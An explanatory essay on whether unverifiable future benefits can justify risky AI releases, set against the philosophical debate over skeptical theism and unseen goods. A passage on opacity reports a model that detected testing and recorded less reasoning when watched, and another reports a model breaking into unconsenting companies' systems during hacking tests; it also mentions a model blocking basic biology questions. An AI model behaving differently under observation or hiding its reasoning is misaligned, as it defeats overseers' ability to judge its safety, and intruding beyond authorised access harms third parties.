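# Whether unverifiable future benefits can justify risky AI releases

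## What does it mean to justify a release by benefits nobody can yet check?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes release systems that they themselves describe as risky, and defend the release by pointing to good that the technology has yet to do, such as curing major diseases. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a short version of this defence in October 2026, when he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and of "people having the agency". The harms can begin on the day of a release, while many of the benefits would come later, if at all. These are *unverifiable benefits*, meaning that nobody can show they are real or likely when the decision is made, though they may become checkable later.

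Altman was answering a question about how OpenAI differs from its rival Anthropic, in an interview for the first edition of Decoded, Politico's daily newsletter and podcast. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Altman backed that call the same day, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the two men are closer than the headlines suggest. Altman rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco" should hold it and dole out the benefits, though he said he understood that view (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*). Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the rules it proposes would apply only to frontier models, the most advanced ones.

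The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes Altman's defence most fully. He favours "lighter-touch" regulation and grants that harm will follow "as society figures out the resilience". He would not give up AI's gains for a guarantee of no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good with it than bad. But he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of human control over AI. Tom's Guide took this to mean that he doubts such risks exist, which is probably a misreading. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals 'two ways AI progress could go very badly'* recorded that in September he had called loss of control "unacceptable" and named a second danger, that one person, company or country might gain too much power through AI.

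Most of the replies were about the headline sentence. Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the bad things Altman meant were tens of millions of lost jobs, mass surveillance, a mental health crisis among children, a financial crisis or extinction. Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?'*, which carried his reply, added that Altman had not elaborated. Adam Carlson, who founded a polling firm, made the same complaint in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). The complaint is only partly fair, because Altman did name hacks, misuse and scams on one side of his line and loss of control on the other. But several items on Sanders's list, including mass unemployment and a financial crisis, fall somewhere in between, and the published quotations don't show which side he would put them on.

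Other critics mainly questioned whether Altman had the right to accept harms on everyone's behalf. Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* paraphrases JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, as saying that Altman should not decide for humanity what it must put up with. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said nearly the same two days after the interview appeared: "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us" (International Business Times, *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI*). The critics disagree on a remedy. Sanders wants an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Pritzker had said in September that "we don't need to shut it down entirely", and he told ABC News that a ban could not work, according to Mint's *AI 'dangerous on level of nuclear weapons'*.

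### The argument in premises

Stripped of its setting, the defence runs as follows:

1. The release exposes people to a risk of harm.
2. The benefits of the release are greater than the harm.
3. Nobody can now show that the benefits are real or likely.
4. So the release is justified.

Altman would not accept all of this reconstruction. He restricts premise 1 to harms short of catastrophe, and he asserts premise 2 with confidence. Premise 3 comes from his critics. The New Republic's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*, for instance, calls the promised goods "largely speculative". Premise 3 also doesn't apply to one of the benefits he claims. If ordinary people gain "agency" by having a powerful tool, they gain it when the tool arrives, so this benefit doesn't depend on a forecast about cancer. Whether it outweighs a stranger's loss to a scam depends more on values than on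 evidence.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that greater benefits are enough to justify a release, regardless of who bears the harm and who decides. Pritzker and DeSantis reject that premise, and they could reject it even if Altman's calculation were correct.

Premise 3 looks like a concession, and it seems to undermine premise 2, because if nobody can show that a benefit is likely, the developer can't either. A defender can respond in several ways. One is to appeal to the record of technology in general. A writer in The Argument, an online magazine, says that all major breakthroughs are disruptive and that higher living standards make the disruption worth it. The same writer thinks AI carries greater risks than any other technology, so the record may not transfer. Another response is the expected-value case, which holds that a large enough benefit is worth pursuing even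 at poor odds. A third is to argue that nobody should expect to see the benefits yet, so the failure to see them doesn't count against them. This last version is attractive because it needs no evidence of any kind, but it is suspect for the same reason.

Premise 2 also depends on a comparison. The benefit that matters is the difference between releasing now and the best alternative, which might be a later release or a restricted one. Suppose a cure would arrive in 2040 with the release and in 2042 without it. The benefit of the release is then having the cure two years sooner, which is a great deal but less than the full value of the cure. Rodriguez (2026) makes a version of this point in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. A halt to more powerful models would leave today's models in use, and she thinks these alone could still transform science and medicine. On that view,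 a defender of the next release can claim only the benefits that the next system adds.

### Three grades of benefit claim

"The benefits of AI" covers claims with very different levels of support, and much of the disagreement over Altman's remark comes from treating them alike.

Some benefits are already supported by evidence from trials or use. Emma Pierson, an AI professor who has worked on medical data, gives examples in her June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. Some algorithms match or beat radiologists at many types of image analysis, and her doctoral students, who once wrote code to analyse medical data, now describe the analysis in plain English and leave the coding to AI. Anyone with access can check these claims by comparing the algorithms' readings with the radiologists' or by watching the students work. The claims are also narrower than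 they sound. An algorithm may read scans as accurately as a doctor, but whether patients then live longer has to be measured separately.

Other claims extrapolate from a trend. The best-known is Amodei's prediction that AI could compress a century of science into a decade and perhaps cut cancer mortality by 95 per cent. AI systems have improved very fast at mathematics and programming, but this supports the prediction only if similar progress is possible in medicine. Pierson doubts that it is. A chess program can generate endless data by playing itself, experiment freely and observe exactly what happens, and mathematics and coding share these features. Cancer research has finite data, its trials can go only as fast as patients' bodies respond, and researchers may not experiment freely on patients. Her objection does not show that the forecast is false, but it suggests what evidence to look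 for. The forecast gains support if AI starts to shorten the slow biological steps, and loses some if AI speeds up only the thinking between them.

When people discuss AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, they can easily move from a tested result to an extrapolation without noticing. Tests have shown that AlphaFold predicts structures with great accuracy. The claim that such systems will transform drug development is an extrapolation, and Pierson observes that no revolution in drug development has yet followed.

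Nobody can assess some of the promised benefits today. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* collects several from Silicon Valley. Altman has talked of uploading his brain to the cloud, and the investor Marc Andreessen has written of people becoming "technological supermen". No trial provides evidence for these outcomes, and no trend leads to them by steps that anyone could check. Altman's claim of "orders of magnitude more" good than bad is closer to this kind of claim than its wording suggests, because it compares two totals of future acts by everyone who will ever use the technology, and he has counted neither. Some of the good is surely real, and some of it is measurable today, but nobody can yet measure the ratio of good to bad.

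### Uncertainty, risk and opacity

A benefit can be uncertain without being unverifiable. A hospital that does not know whether a screening tool will find more tumours can test it on a thousand old scans whose outcomes are already known. Before the test, the hospital can still put a rough probability on success. An unverifiable benefit is one that nobody has a way to check when the decision is made. It may still be likely, because the term describes only what people can establish at that time.

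The same standard applies to harms. Nobody has measured the probability that humans will lose control of AI or the probability that AI will cure cancer. Critics who dismiss the cure as speculation but treat extinction as a premise should explain the difference. One possible reason is the burden of proof, which requires one side to supply the evidence or lose the argument. In *Society Is Not Software*, Littlejohn places this burden on the innovator. He draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, who argued that a working society is much easier to break than to put back together. A defender of fast release can answer that delay can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die while waiting for a treatment.

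It also helps to distinguish actual harms from imposed risks. A person who loses her savings to an AI-written scam has suffered a harm. Her neighbour, whom the scammers could have reached but did not, has borne a risk, and that risk was *imposed* if he never agreed to it. When a product is released to enough people, imposing even a small risk on each makes it almost certain that some will be harmed. Suppose a system gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of losing their savings. Each person could reasonably ignore that risk, but the developer should expect about a hundred victims and can be practically certain that there will be some. This is why Altman could say flatly that bad things "are going to happen" even though nobody could say to whom.

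Calling the people at risk "users" also overstates how far they have consented. Someone who signs up for a chatbot has agreed to something, however vaguely. But Mint cites reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three protected company systems in May while researchers were testing its hacking skills, and those companies had not agreed to the test. Proton, a firm that sells private email, made the same complaint when it said that Altman accepts bad things "as long as they happen to you", a line Cybernews reprinted.

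A system is opaque when people, sometimes including its own developer, cannot tell how it works or what it will do. Rodriguez gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. By her account, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. If that account is right, the testers' findings were not enough to apply Altman's limit, because a company that will accept scams but not catastrophe has to know which of the two a model could cause.

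The reasons for a release can be opaque too, when outsiders cannot see the evidence a company had or how the company weighed it. This does not depend on how well the system is understood, since a company might keep secret its reasons for releasing a simple program or publish in full its reasons for releasing a baffling one. An *opaque release* is one in which outsiders can inspect neither the workings of the system nor the evidence and reasons behind its release. More research may be the only way to make an opaque system understandable, but a company could disclose its reasons at any time. The New Republic gives a reason to want that disclosure, which is that the executives who judge that the good outweighs the bad also profit from that judgment.

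### A patient who would rather wait

In her essay, Pierson writes about the bargain as someone who stands to gain from it. She is 35, was once mentored by Amodei, and carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45, and surgeons had removed Pierson's ovaries a few weeks before she wrote the essay. She has strong reason to want a powerful medical AI soon, yet she found herself hoping that GPT-6, which had not yet been released, would disappoint.

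She has two independent reasons. One is that she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon, "certainly not enough to bet my life on it", and she reports that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of the laboratories do. The other is that a more powerful AI would bring other changes too. She says she would cheer if a cancer cure were the only result, but she argues that institutions cannot cope with the rest, and cites the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as evidence. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it initially blocked most basic biology questions, and for a while the model was less useful to cancer researchers than its weaker predecessors. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. The precautions against the model's risks thus took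 away the benefit that was supposed to justify those risks.

Her testimony refutes the idea that only people with nothing at stake want to go slower. But she doesn't speak for other patients, and her first reason is a forecast. Someone with a few months to live, or someone who thinks a cure is close, could accept all her facts about Fable 5 and still choose speed. Advocates of acceleration point to what they call the invisible graveyard, the people whom a faster technology would have saved. Tristan Harris describes their argument in the Center for Humane Technology's *why superintelligence wont cure cancer*. It says that cancer kills almost ten million people a year, and that if AI can cure it, whoever slows AI down is in effect letting people die. Andreessen's manifesto, which Prospect quotes, is blunter: "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Harris, whose mother died of cancer, questions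 whether AI can cure cancer. But the argument does show that Pierson's preference for delay, like Altman's preference, places a burden on people who never agreed to it.

Separating the premises of this argument raises several distinct questions. If nobody can see a benefit, is that evidence against it, or only a sign of how little anyone can see? Philosophers of religion have debated a closely related question for decades, asking whether God might permit suffering for the sake of goods beyond human knowledge. If unseen goods can excuse one harm, is there any harm they could not excuse? Does a defence built for an all-knowing and perfectly good being also apply to a company with competitors and shareholders? Can the size of a hoped-for benefit make up for not knowing how likely it is? What does a developer owe to people who never accepted the risk and cannot inspect its source? How much proof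 should a release require, given what societies already ask of other dangerous technologies and that some benefits of AI may be testable now?

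## How does skeptical theism use unseen goods to defend the permission of harm?

Philosophers of religion discuss unseen goods as part of the problem of evil. Classical theists believe in a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a God would know about all suffering and could prevent it, and we would expect him to want to, so the suffering in the world looks like evidence that he does not exist. *Skeptical theism* is the view that our failure to see a good reason for some evil is no evidence that God lacks one, because our grasp of goods and their connections is too limited. Without claiming to know why God permits any particular evil, its defenders hold only that, if he exists, we should expect many of his reasons to escape us. Perrine and Wykstra (2017) point out in *Skeptical Theism* that an atheist could agree with this, since it concerns only what to expect if God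 exists.

### Rowe's fawn

In 1979 William Rowe published the argument that skeptical theists first set out to answer. His example, which he retold in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* (2006), is a fawn in a forest fire that lightning has started. The fire burns the fawn horribly, and it suffers for five days before it dies. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. If God exists, he prevents intense suffering unless preventing it would lose some greater good.
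2. Some intense suffering serves no such good.
3. So God does not exist.

Under Premise 1, a good that follows from suffering justifies God in permitting it only if God could not have obtained that good otherwise. This standard is demanding. A surgeon can justify causing pain if no painless treatment exists, but an all-powerful being could presumably have made one.

Rowe thought that both theists and atheists should accept premise 1. Peter van Inwagen, a theist, doubts it. He observes that a ten-year prison sentence might work just as well if it were a day shorter, but a just judge need not keep removing days until no sentence is left. The judge has to stop somewhere, and God might also have to choose an arbitrary cut-off for suffering. Most of the debate, however, concerns premise 2.

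Using a fawn as the example makes premise 2 hard to reject. A theodicy is an account of God's actual reasons for permitting evil, and two familiar theodicies appeal to the value of free will and to the way hardship builds character. The fawn's pain does not result from its own free choices or improve its character. Later discussions added the rape and murder of a five-year-old girl. Somebody did choose freely in that case, but it is still very hard to name a good that would justify God in not intervening.

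Rowe supports premise 2 by arguing that, however hard we look, we see no good that would justify God in permitting the fawn's pain. It therefore appears that there is no such good, so there probably is none. Philosophers call this move from seeing no justifying good to concluding that there probably is none the *noseeum inference*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Stephen Wykstra took the name from the no-see-um, an insect that is usually too small to see but can still leave a welt.

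### When does failing to see something count?

Many noseeum inferences are good. If I look into an ordinary garage and see no car, I can conclude that there is no car in it, because I would have noticed one. If I see no woodworm eggs, I can't conclude much about woodworm, because I could easily have missed the eggs.

Wykstra turned this thought into a rule in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (1984). He imagines a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle, inspects it carefully and says that it appears to be free of germs. The doctor is not entitled to say even "appears", because the needle would look the same with germs on it. Wykstra named his rule CORNEA (the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access). Under this rule, a person may claim "it appears that p" on the basis of what she has observed only if it is reasonable for her to believe that, given her faculties and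 how she has used them, her observations would probably have been noticeably different if p were false.

Rowe accepted the rule, so the dispute moved to whether the fawn case satisfies it. Wykstra argues that if a good did justify God in permitting the fawn's pain, we should not expect to have noticed it. He suggests that God's wisdom exceeds ours roughly as much as an adult's exceeds a one-month-old baby's, and a baby cannot work out why its parents allow most of the pains they do.

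The comparison between God and a parent supports part of Wykstra's argument. Rowe granted that God would know of many goods beyond our understanding, including goods in the distant future, but denied that this gives us reason to think God permits present suffering for the sake of those goods. Wykstra replied that the wiser and better parents are, the more often they act for ends their child can't yet grasp, as when they save for college. He added that a universe with such a creator would probably have moral depths, much as physicists keep finding physical depths that earlier generations had not suspected.

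Rowe also used the comparison with parents against skeptical theism. When a loving parent lets a child go through a painful operation, the parent stays close and comforts the child. Many people who suffer find no such comfort from God, and nobody tells them what the suffering is for. Michael Bergmann, another leading skeptical theist, would answer that God's silence might itself serve a good we don't know about. That answer is consistent, but it takes away much of the comparison's force. Wykstra compared God to a good parent to explain why we don't see God's reasons. If God may differ from good parents in how he treats a suffering child, he may differ from them in other ways too, so it is less clear what we can learn about him from parents.

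### Are the goods we know a fair sample?

Rowe later stopped appealing to how things appear and argued by ordinary induction that, since no good we know of would justify God in permitting these evils, probably no good at all would. In the same way, a gardener who has grown many kinds of hot pepper and never seen one flower in early spring can conclude that hot peppers don't flower then. But if she has only grown habaneros, she isn't justified in generalising to all hot peppers, because her sample may not be representative.

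William Alston and Bergmann argue that Rowe is in the position of the gardener with only habaneros. Nobody picked the goods we know of at random from all the goods there could be, and nobody has charted the whole range to see how much of it we have covered. Bergmann (2001) put the point in three theses:

- Goods: we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of all possible goods.
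- Evils: we have no good reason to think that the evils we know of are representative of all possible evils.
- Connections: we have no good reason to think that the links we know of, between possible goods and the permission of possible evils, are representative of all such links.

Bergmann uses "link" to mean an entailment, where a certain good could not exist unless God permitted a certain evil. The thesis about these links also casts doubt on Rowe's starting point, that no good we know of would justify the fawn's pain. A good as familiar as happiness or friendship might require the permission of some evil in a way nobody has worked out, just as a chess beginner may know that a grandmaster is trying to win but have no idea how a particular move helps. In 2009 Bergmann added that we have no good reason to trust our impression of the total value of very complex states of affairs.

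In *The Inductive Argument from Evil and the Human Cognitive Condition* (1991), Alston had already traced this ignorance to six limits on human judgement. We lack data, for example about the remote past and future. Many facts are too complex for us to hold in mind together, as when we try to compare two whole systems of natural law. We find it hard to tell what is metaphysically possible or necessary, and so what even an all-powerful being could bring about. We don't know the full range of possibilities, or the full range of values. And our capacity for well-considered value judgements is limited.

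Most items on Alston's list are hard to deny, whatever one thinks about God. The claim that there may be kinds of value we have never encountered is more speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because ignorance about connections would be enough. These limits could hide evils as easily as goods. Bergmann's theses are neutral in this way, since he claims only that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative, not that they are unrepresentative.

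### How far should a failed search move us?

A little probability theory shows how much the defence achieves. Suppose we search carefully for a good that would justify some evil and find nothing. Let *s* be the probability that such a search finds nothing even though a justifying good exists. If no justifying good exists, the search is certain to find nothing. Let *p* be the probability we gave to a justifying good before we searched. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of a hidden good after the failed search:

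*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

Start from *p* = 0.5, so that we are evenly divided.

| *s*: chance of missing a good that exists | Probability of a hidden good after the search |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

With *s* = 0.2, the search is like looking for a car in a garage. We would probably have found the good if it existed, so our failure is substantial evidence against it and lowers its probability from 0.5 to about 0.17. The probability barely changes with *s* = 0.95, when the search is more like looking for germs on a needle. Rowe and Wykstra can agree on the formula and that the search failed, but still disagree about God because they disagree about *s*.

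In *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra and Perrine restate the 1984 rule in terms of probability and apply it to "levering evidence", which is strong enough to move a person from indecision, at about 0.5, to firm belief, at about 0.99. A failed search for a justifying good can be levering evidence that none exists only if *s*, the probability that the search would fail even if there were such a good, is below 0.5. But a value below 0.5 is not enough by itself. At *s* = 0.2, the probability that none exists rises only to 0.83, and it doesn't reach 0.99 until *s* falls to about 0.01.

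Restating the rule this way also helps with an objection from Justin McBrayer. He describes a man who holds a lottery ticket without knowing how many others exist, learns that there are a million, and concludes that he will lose. The man would have learned the same thing even if he were going to win, so his evidence seems to fail Wykstra's test, although it is obviously good evidence. Wykstra and Perrine reply that the test concerns conditional probabilities, not what would happen in the most similar possible world. Suppose the man first thought it equally likely that the lottery had one ticket or a million. If we know only that he wins, his was almost certainly the only ticket, and the chance that he would have heard of a million is about one in a million, so his evidence passes the test. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply works for every kind of induction.

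The table also shows that the probability after the search never rises above its starting value of 0.5. The defence can block an inference against hidden goods, but our failure to find one is never evidence that one exists, however bad we are at finding them. Someone who began by giving a justifying good one chance in a hundred should, with *s* = 0.95, give it slightly less than that after the search. A theist who is confident that the fawn's suffering has a purpose needs other grounds for that confidence, such as independent reasons to believe in God.

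Wykstra argues that *s* is high, which keeps the probability near 0.49, whereas Bergmann's theses imply only that we don't know what *s* is. If *s* could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability after the search could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so we can't say how much the failed search counts. This uncertainty prevents Rowe from claiming that premise 2 is probably true, but it doesn't show that his evidence is weak.

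### Many searches, and the suffering itself

Even at *s* = 0.95, failing to find a justifying good is slight evidence that there is none. Wykstra at first claimed that Rowe's evidence was not even weak evidence for atheism, but later withdrew this claim as too strong. Because there is so much suffering, a critic can try to add up the slight evidence from many cases. Suppose the probability of God's existence starts at 0.5, and each of fifty evils must have a justifying good if he exists. If each search independently has a 0.95 chance of missing that good, fifty failures lower the probability of God's existence to about 0.07.

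Skeptical theists reply that the fifty failures are not independent. Sunrise and sunset rule out the theory that the Earth circles the sun while always turning the same face towards it, but another thousand sunrises are no evidence against the version in which the Earth also spins. In the same way, one unexplained evil may rule out a version of theism in which God always makes his reasons plain, but the next forty-nine are what we should expect if he usually keeps them hidden. If the hidden-reasons version had 95 per cent of theism's probability to begin with, the first failure lowers theism's probability to 0.49 and the others leave it there.

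The reply is sound as probability theory, but it depends on the 95 per cent figure. Someone who agrees with Rowe that a loving God would usually explain himself might give the hidden-reasons version only 20 per cent, and then the first failure alone lowers the probability of theism to 0.17. A theist who raises the figure merely to fit the evidence is like the astronomers who added epicycles to save the theory that Mars circles the Earth. She needs some reason to expect hidden purposes from God before she looks at the suffering, so the argument depends heavily on the comparison with parents.

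Paul Draper's *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* goes further by separating our inability to explain an evil from the evil itself. Wykstra's rule may show that the inability is not strong evidence against God, but the evil could still be strong evidence. Draper compares theism with the hypothesis of indifference, which holds that no benevolent or malevolent nonhuman person is responsible for the condition of sentient beings. On that hypothesis, we would expect pain and pleasure to serve their biological roles of deterring harmful behaviour and rewarding useful behaviour, whether or not anybody deserves them. If God exists, we might expect them to serve moral purposes as well. Draper thinks what we observe fits the hypothesis of indifference much better.

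Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, concede that what answered Rowe may not be enough to answer Draper. The usual reply to Draper is that we don't know what pattern of pain and pleasure to expect from God, so we can't tell whether theism predicts the actual pattern badly. But this reply also weakens arguments for God's existence. If we can't say how probable the world's pain would be under theism, it is hard to see how we could say how probable its beauty or order would be.

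### Could any evidence count against hidden goods?

As an account of evidence, skeptical theism faces one main criticism, which is that it seems to protect too much. If God's purposes are beyond us, then it seems that no amount of suffering could count against him, even in a world where every creature lived in endless agony. (A companion objection about everyday moral judgement raises separate issues.)

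Perrine and Wykstra reply that people can know very little without being totally ignorant. Most people can't second-guess the budget of a large state university, with its many campuses, loans and tax rules, but they could recognise mismanagement if the trustees closed the chemistry department and filled the laboratories with video games. Bergmann adds that a skeptical theist may also believe that a good God would never create a world in which every sentient creature has a life that is bad on balance. Such a world would then refute theism, so skeptical theism does not strictly imply that no evidence could count against theism. But, as Perrine and Wykstra note, this reply is convincing only if skeptical theists can still have good reason to believe Bergmann's principle. If we know so little about possible goods, it isn't obvious how we know that none of them could justify such a world.

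The criticism also applies beyond suffering. Geologists believe the Earth is very old because they would expect different evidence from a young Earth. But suppose God might have an unseen reason to let the evidence mislead us. If a skeptical theist can't say this is improbable, she can't say the evidence would be different if the Earth were young, so under Wykstra's own rule she seems unable to rely on it. Some defenders answer that we can know things about the world without first ruling out a deceiving God, just as we can trust our eyes without first ruling out an evil demon. Perrine and Wykstra suspect that standard answers to the evil demon argument would work here too, but they admit they have no obviously satisfactory response.

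## Does appeal to unseen goods undermine ordinary moral judgement?

Skeptical theists make a claim about what people may infer, but some critics think it would also affect what people can decide to do. According to the *moral-practice objection*, if unseen goods might justify any harm, we lose our grounds for preventing or condemning harm in ordinary life. Suppose a boy has fallen off his bicycle on a quiet road and will bleed to death without help. A woman walking past knows how to stop the bleeding and has a phone to call an ambulance. Helping would take her half an hour and put nobody at risk. She plainly ought to help, but according to the objection, a skeptical theist can't explain how she knows this.

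### From God's inaction to the bystander's

God, if he exists, could also save the boy. A skeptical theist says we can't call it unlikely that some good beyond our knowledge justifies God in letting him bleed. Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* (2003), ask why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to the woman. Adapted to the rescue case, their argument runs:

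1. The limits of human knowledge are enough, by themselves, to stop us calling it unlikely that an unseen good justifies God in not saving the boy.
2. If those limits have this effect on our judgement of God's inaction, they have the same effect on our judgement of the woman's. So we can't call it unlikely that an unseen good would justify her in walking on.
3. If she can't call that unlikely, she can't reason her way to the conclusion that she ought, all things considered, to help.
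4. But she can reason her way to that conclusion.
5. So premise 1 is false.

Almeida and Oppy present skeptical theists with a dilemma. If our ignorance of goods is deep enough to block the argument from evil, it also blocks the woman's reasoning, and if it is milder, it leaves both intact. They don't claim that God does not exist, or that we know more about goods than we think.

They also allow that a theist with good independent reasons to believe in God can infer that an unseen good probably justifies the boy's suffering. This theist may add that God has assured us that no such good bears on our own choices. But this reasoning relies on more than the limits of human knowledge, and skeptical theists had hoped that those limits alone would show everyone, including atheists, that Rowe's inference fails.

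Several replies to premise 2 rely on differences between God and a passer-by. Parents have the right to send their son to a local school where he'll be a little unhappy, for the good of the community, but a stranger doesn't. Perhaps a creator has far greater rights of this kind. Almeida and Oppy answer that such differences concern goods and rights we already know about. If unknown goods might depend on God's inaction, other unknown goods might depend on the woman's. A skeptical theist can't rule out that the boy's suffering will bring great benefits in the next life, which her help would take away.

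Michael Bergmann and Michael Rea replied in 2005 that Bergmann's theses about our limited sample of goods concerned only the goods that might justify God. Almeida and Oppy, in *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, observe that Bergmann had based those theses on the weakness of our minds and the vastness and complexity of reality. Both grounds apply equally when we ask what would justify a human being. Howard-Snyder (2009), in *Epistemic Humility, Arguments from Evil, and Moral Skepticism*, says that a skeptic about God's reasons need not take a position on ours. That is consistent, but a skeptic who treats the two cases differently still needs to give a reason.

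One difference between God and the woman does seem important. God would know what the unseen good was and could permit the suffering for its sake, whereas she could only bring it about by accident. This doesn't make an unseen good any less likely in her case, so it isn't an objection to premise 2. But it casts doubt on premise 3, because a good that she can't aim at may be irrelevant to what she ought to do.

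### Does the bystander need a noseeum inference?

Almeida and Oppy support premise 3 by setting out how the woman would ordinarily reason. They use the term "pro tanto reason" for a reason that counts in favour of an act but that other reasons may outweigh. With a small clarification from their later paper, her reasoning goes like this:

- I have a pro tanto reason to help the boy.
- I have found no reason against helping that outweighs it.
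- So there is no such reason.
- So I ought, all things considered, to help.

The third line is a noseeum inference, like the one Rowe drew about the fawn.

Their example of a choice unrelated to morality is a man choosing his breakfast. His choice of cereal might decide the next election through a chain of causes that nobody could trace. He rightly gives this a negligible probability and ignores it. If he refused to give it any probability, he would have to take seriously that whichever cereal he chose might bring about the result he dreads. He would still eat something, but his choice would be arbitrary.

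The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the rescue case, if the boy's life counts as 1 and the woman's help has probability *q* of destroying some unseen good worth 100, then helping has an expected value of 1 − 100*q* compared with walking on. She should help if *q* is below 0.01 and walk on if it is above. But if she can't narrow *q* down between 0 and 1, the expected value could be anything from 1 to −99, and she can't use the calculation to decide. Almeida and Oppy stress that the values need not be those of consequences. Rights and duties raise the same problem, because she must still judge whether she has overlooked any that matter.

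They object that her ignorance would leave her with no reasoned answer at all, not that it would give her a reason to walk on. If she did walk on, a skeptical theist would have no basis for saying that she was wrong.

### What changes if the bystander believes in God?

Stephen Maitzen's version of the objection relies on belief in God as well as on ignorance. If a perfect God lets a child suffer only when the child will be better off for it in the end, a believer who finds a bleeding boy has positive grounds to expect that he will gain if she walks on and God lets him bleed. Her reason to help then seems to disappear. Maitzen concludes that such a God is incompatible with ordinary morality, which requires her to help.

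An example from Howard-Snyder partly answers this question, though he uses it for another purpose. God lets a stranded motorist wait beside her car so that a passing driver can freely choose to change her tyre. The driver has the time and the tools, but he doesn't stop. Howard-Snyder thinks God may still have been justified, even though the hoped-for good never came about. If so, God can be justified in permitting suffering even when the person who ignores it is not, because God permitted it in the hope that this person would help.

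The boy's case could be similar, but Howard-Snyder admits that the example is much harder to defend if God knows in advance what people will freely do. Maitzen's premise also requires the boy himself to gain, and a stranger's chance to be kind does not by itself benefit him.

Scott Sehon draws a wider conclusion, that skeptical theism would leave us unable to make any moral judgements. William Hasker is more concerned with how we judge past events. Suppose the woman helps and the boy dies anyway. Most of us would say it would have been better if he had lived. A skeptical theist seems unable to say so, because for all she knows his death served some greater good. She can say that the death was bad in itself, and bad as far as anyone can tell. That may be enough for her to grieve, but people usually mean more than that. Most replies are about the woman's duty, and Hasker's problem would remain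 even if she could be certain of it.

### Can we act on the reasons we have?

Bergmann and Rea answer that believers can rely on God's command to help people like the boy, because God would not have given it if an unseen good outweighed it. Almeida and Oppy reply that a skeptical theist can't be sure of this. If God can have unseen reasons for letting a child die, he can have unseen reasons for commanding something that we have better reason not to do. They also doubt that a general command would settle particular cases. God presumably doesn't command us to stop a surgeon from cutting a patient, because the cutting serves a greater good. If we can't tell whether the boy's bleeding also serves a greater good, we can't tell whether the command applies to him.

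Their other answer needs no religious belief. The woman has a strong reason to help. She has found no reason to leave the boy, and she has no reason to think that further inquiry would reveal one before she must decide. So she ought to help. This argument does not include the claim that no hidden reason exists, so it contains no noseeum inference. Almeida and Oppy deny that the conclusion follows without the further premise that an outweighing reason to leave the boy is improbable, which a skeptical theist refuses to assert.

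To show that the premise is unnecessary, Bergmann and Rea imagine a child who will grow up to be a monster and destroy the world. For all his rescuer knows, the world would be better off without him, yet she may still have a duty to save him. Almeida and Oppy agree, but they think the example confuses two kinds of ignorance. Ordinary rescuers often admit that disaster is possible while judging it extremely unlikely. On their reading, a skeptical theist cannot judge how likely disaster is.

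Our judgements after the event don't show whether the woman could decide without any probabilities at all, although they seem at first to favour Bergmann and Rea. If she saves the boy and he starts a war forty years later, few people would say that she should have left him. Few would say that she acted well if she left him out of laziness and his death happened to prevent a war. In both cases we judge her by her reasons, but we also assume that the war was very improbable when she decided. If a reliable forecaster had told her that the boy had an even chance of starting a war, we would expect her to take that into account.

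Almeida and Oppy also imagine someone who wants to cross a room but won't estimate how likely the floorboards are to be rotten. It would be odd for her to walk across confidently just because she had found no reason not to. Bergmann and Rea respond that whatever makes her unwilling to give an estimate, perhaps the age of the house, is probably itself a reason not to step on the floor. They seem to be right. The floor also differs from the rescue because she can avoid falling through it by staying off, whereas the woman on the road might destroy a great unseen good whether she helps or walks on.

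A defender might try to exclude unseen goods by saying that nobody can have a duty she doesn't know about. Almeida and Oppy answer that she can still have a permission she doesn't know about, so the woman might be entitled to walk on without knowing why. People do have rights they don't know about, as when a man has inherited a house but nobody has told him yet. But he can't justify breaking in by saying that, for all he knows, he owns the house. An unknown permission may make an act permissible in fact, but it doesn't make it reasonable to go ahead.

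### Best in fact and right on the evidence

We sometimes use "ought" for the act that would turn out best, and sometimes for the act that a person's evidence supports. Suppose the woman presses her scarf to the boy's wound, and a germ on the scarf that she could not have detected kills him. Using something else would have been better, but she did the right thing given her evidence.

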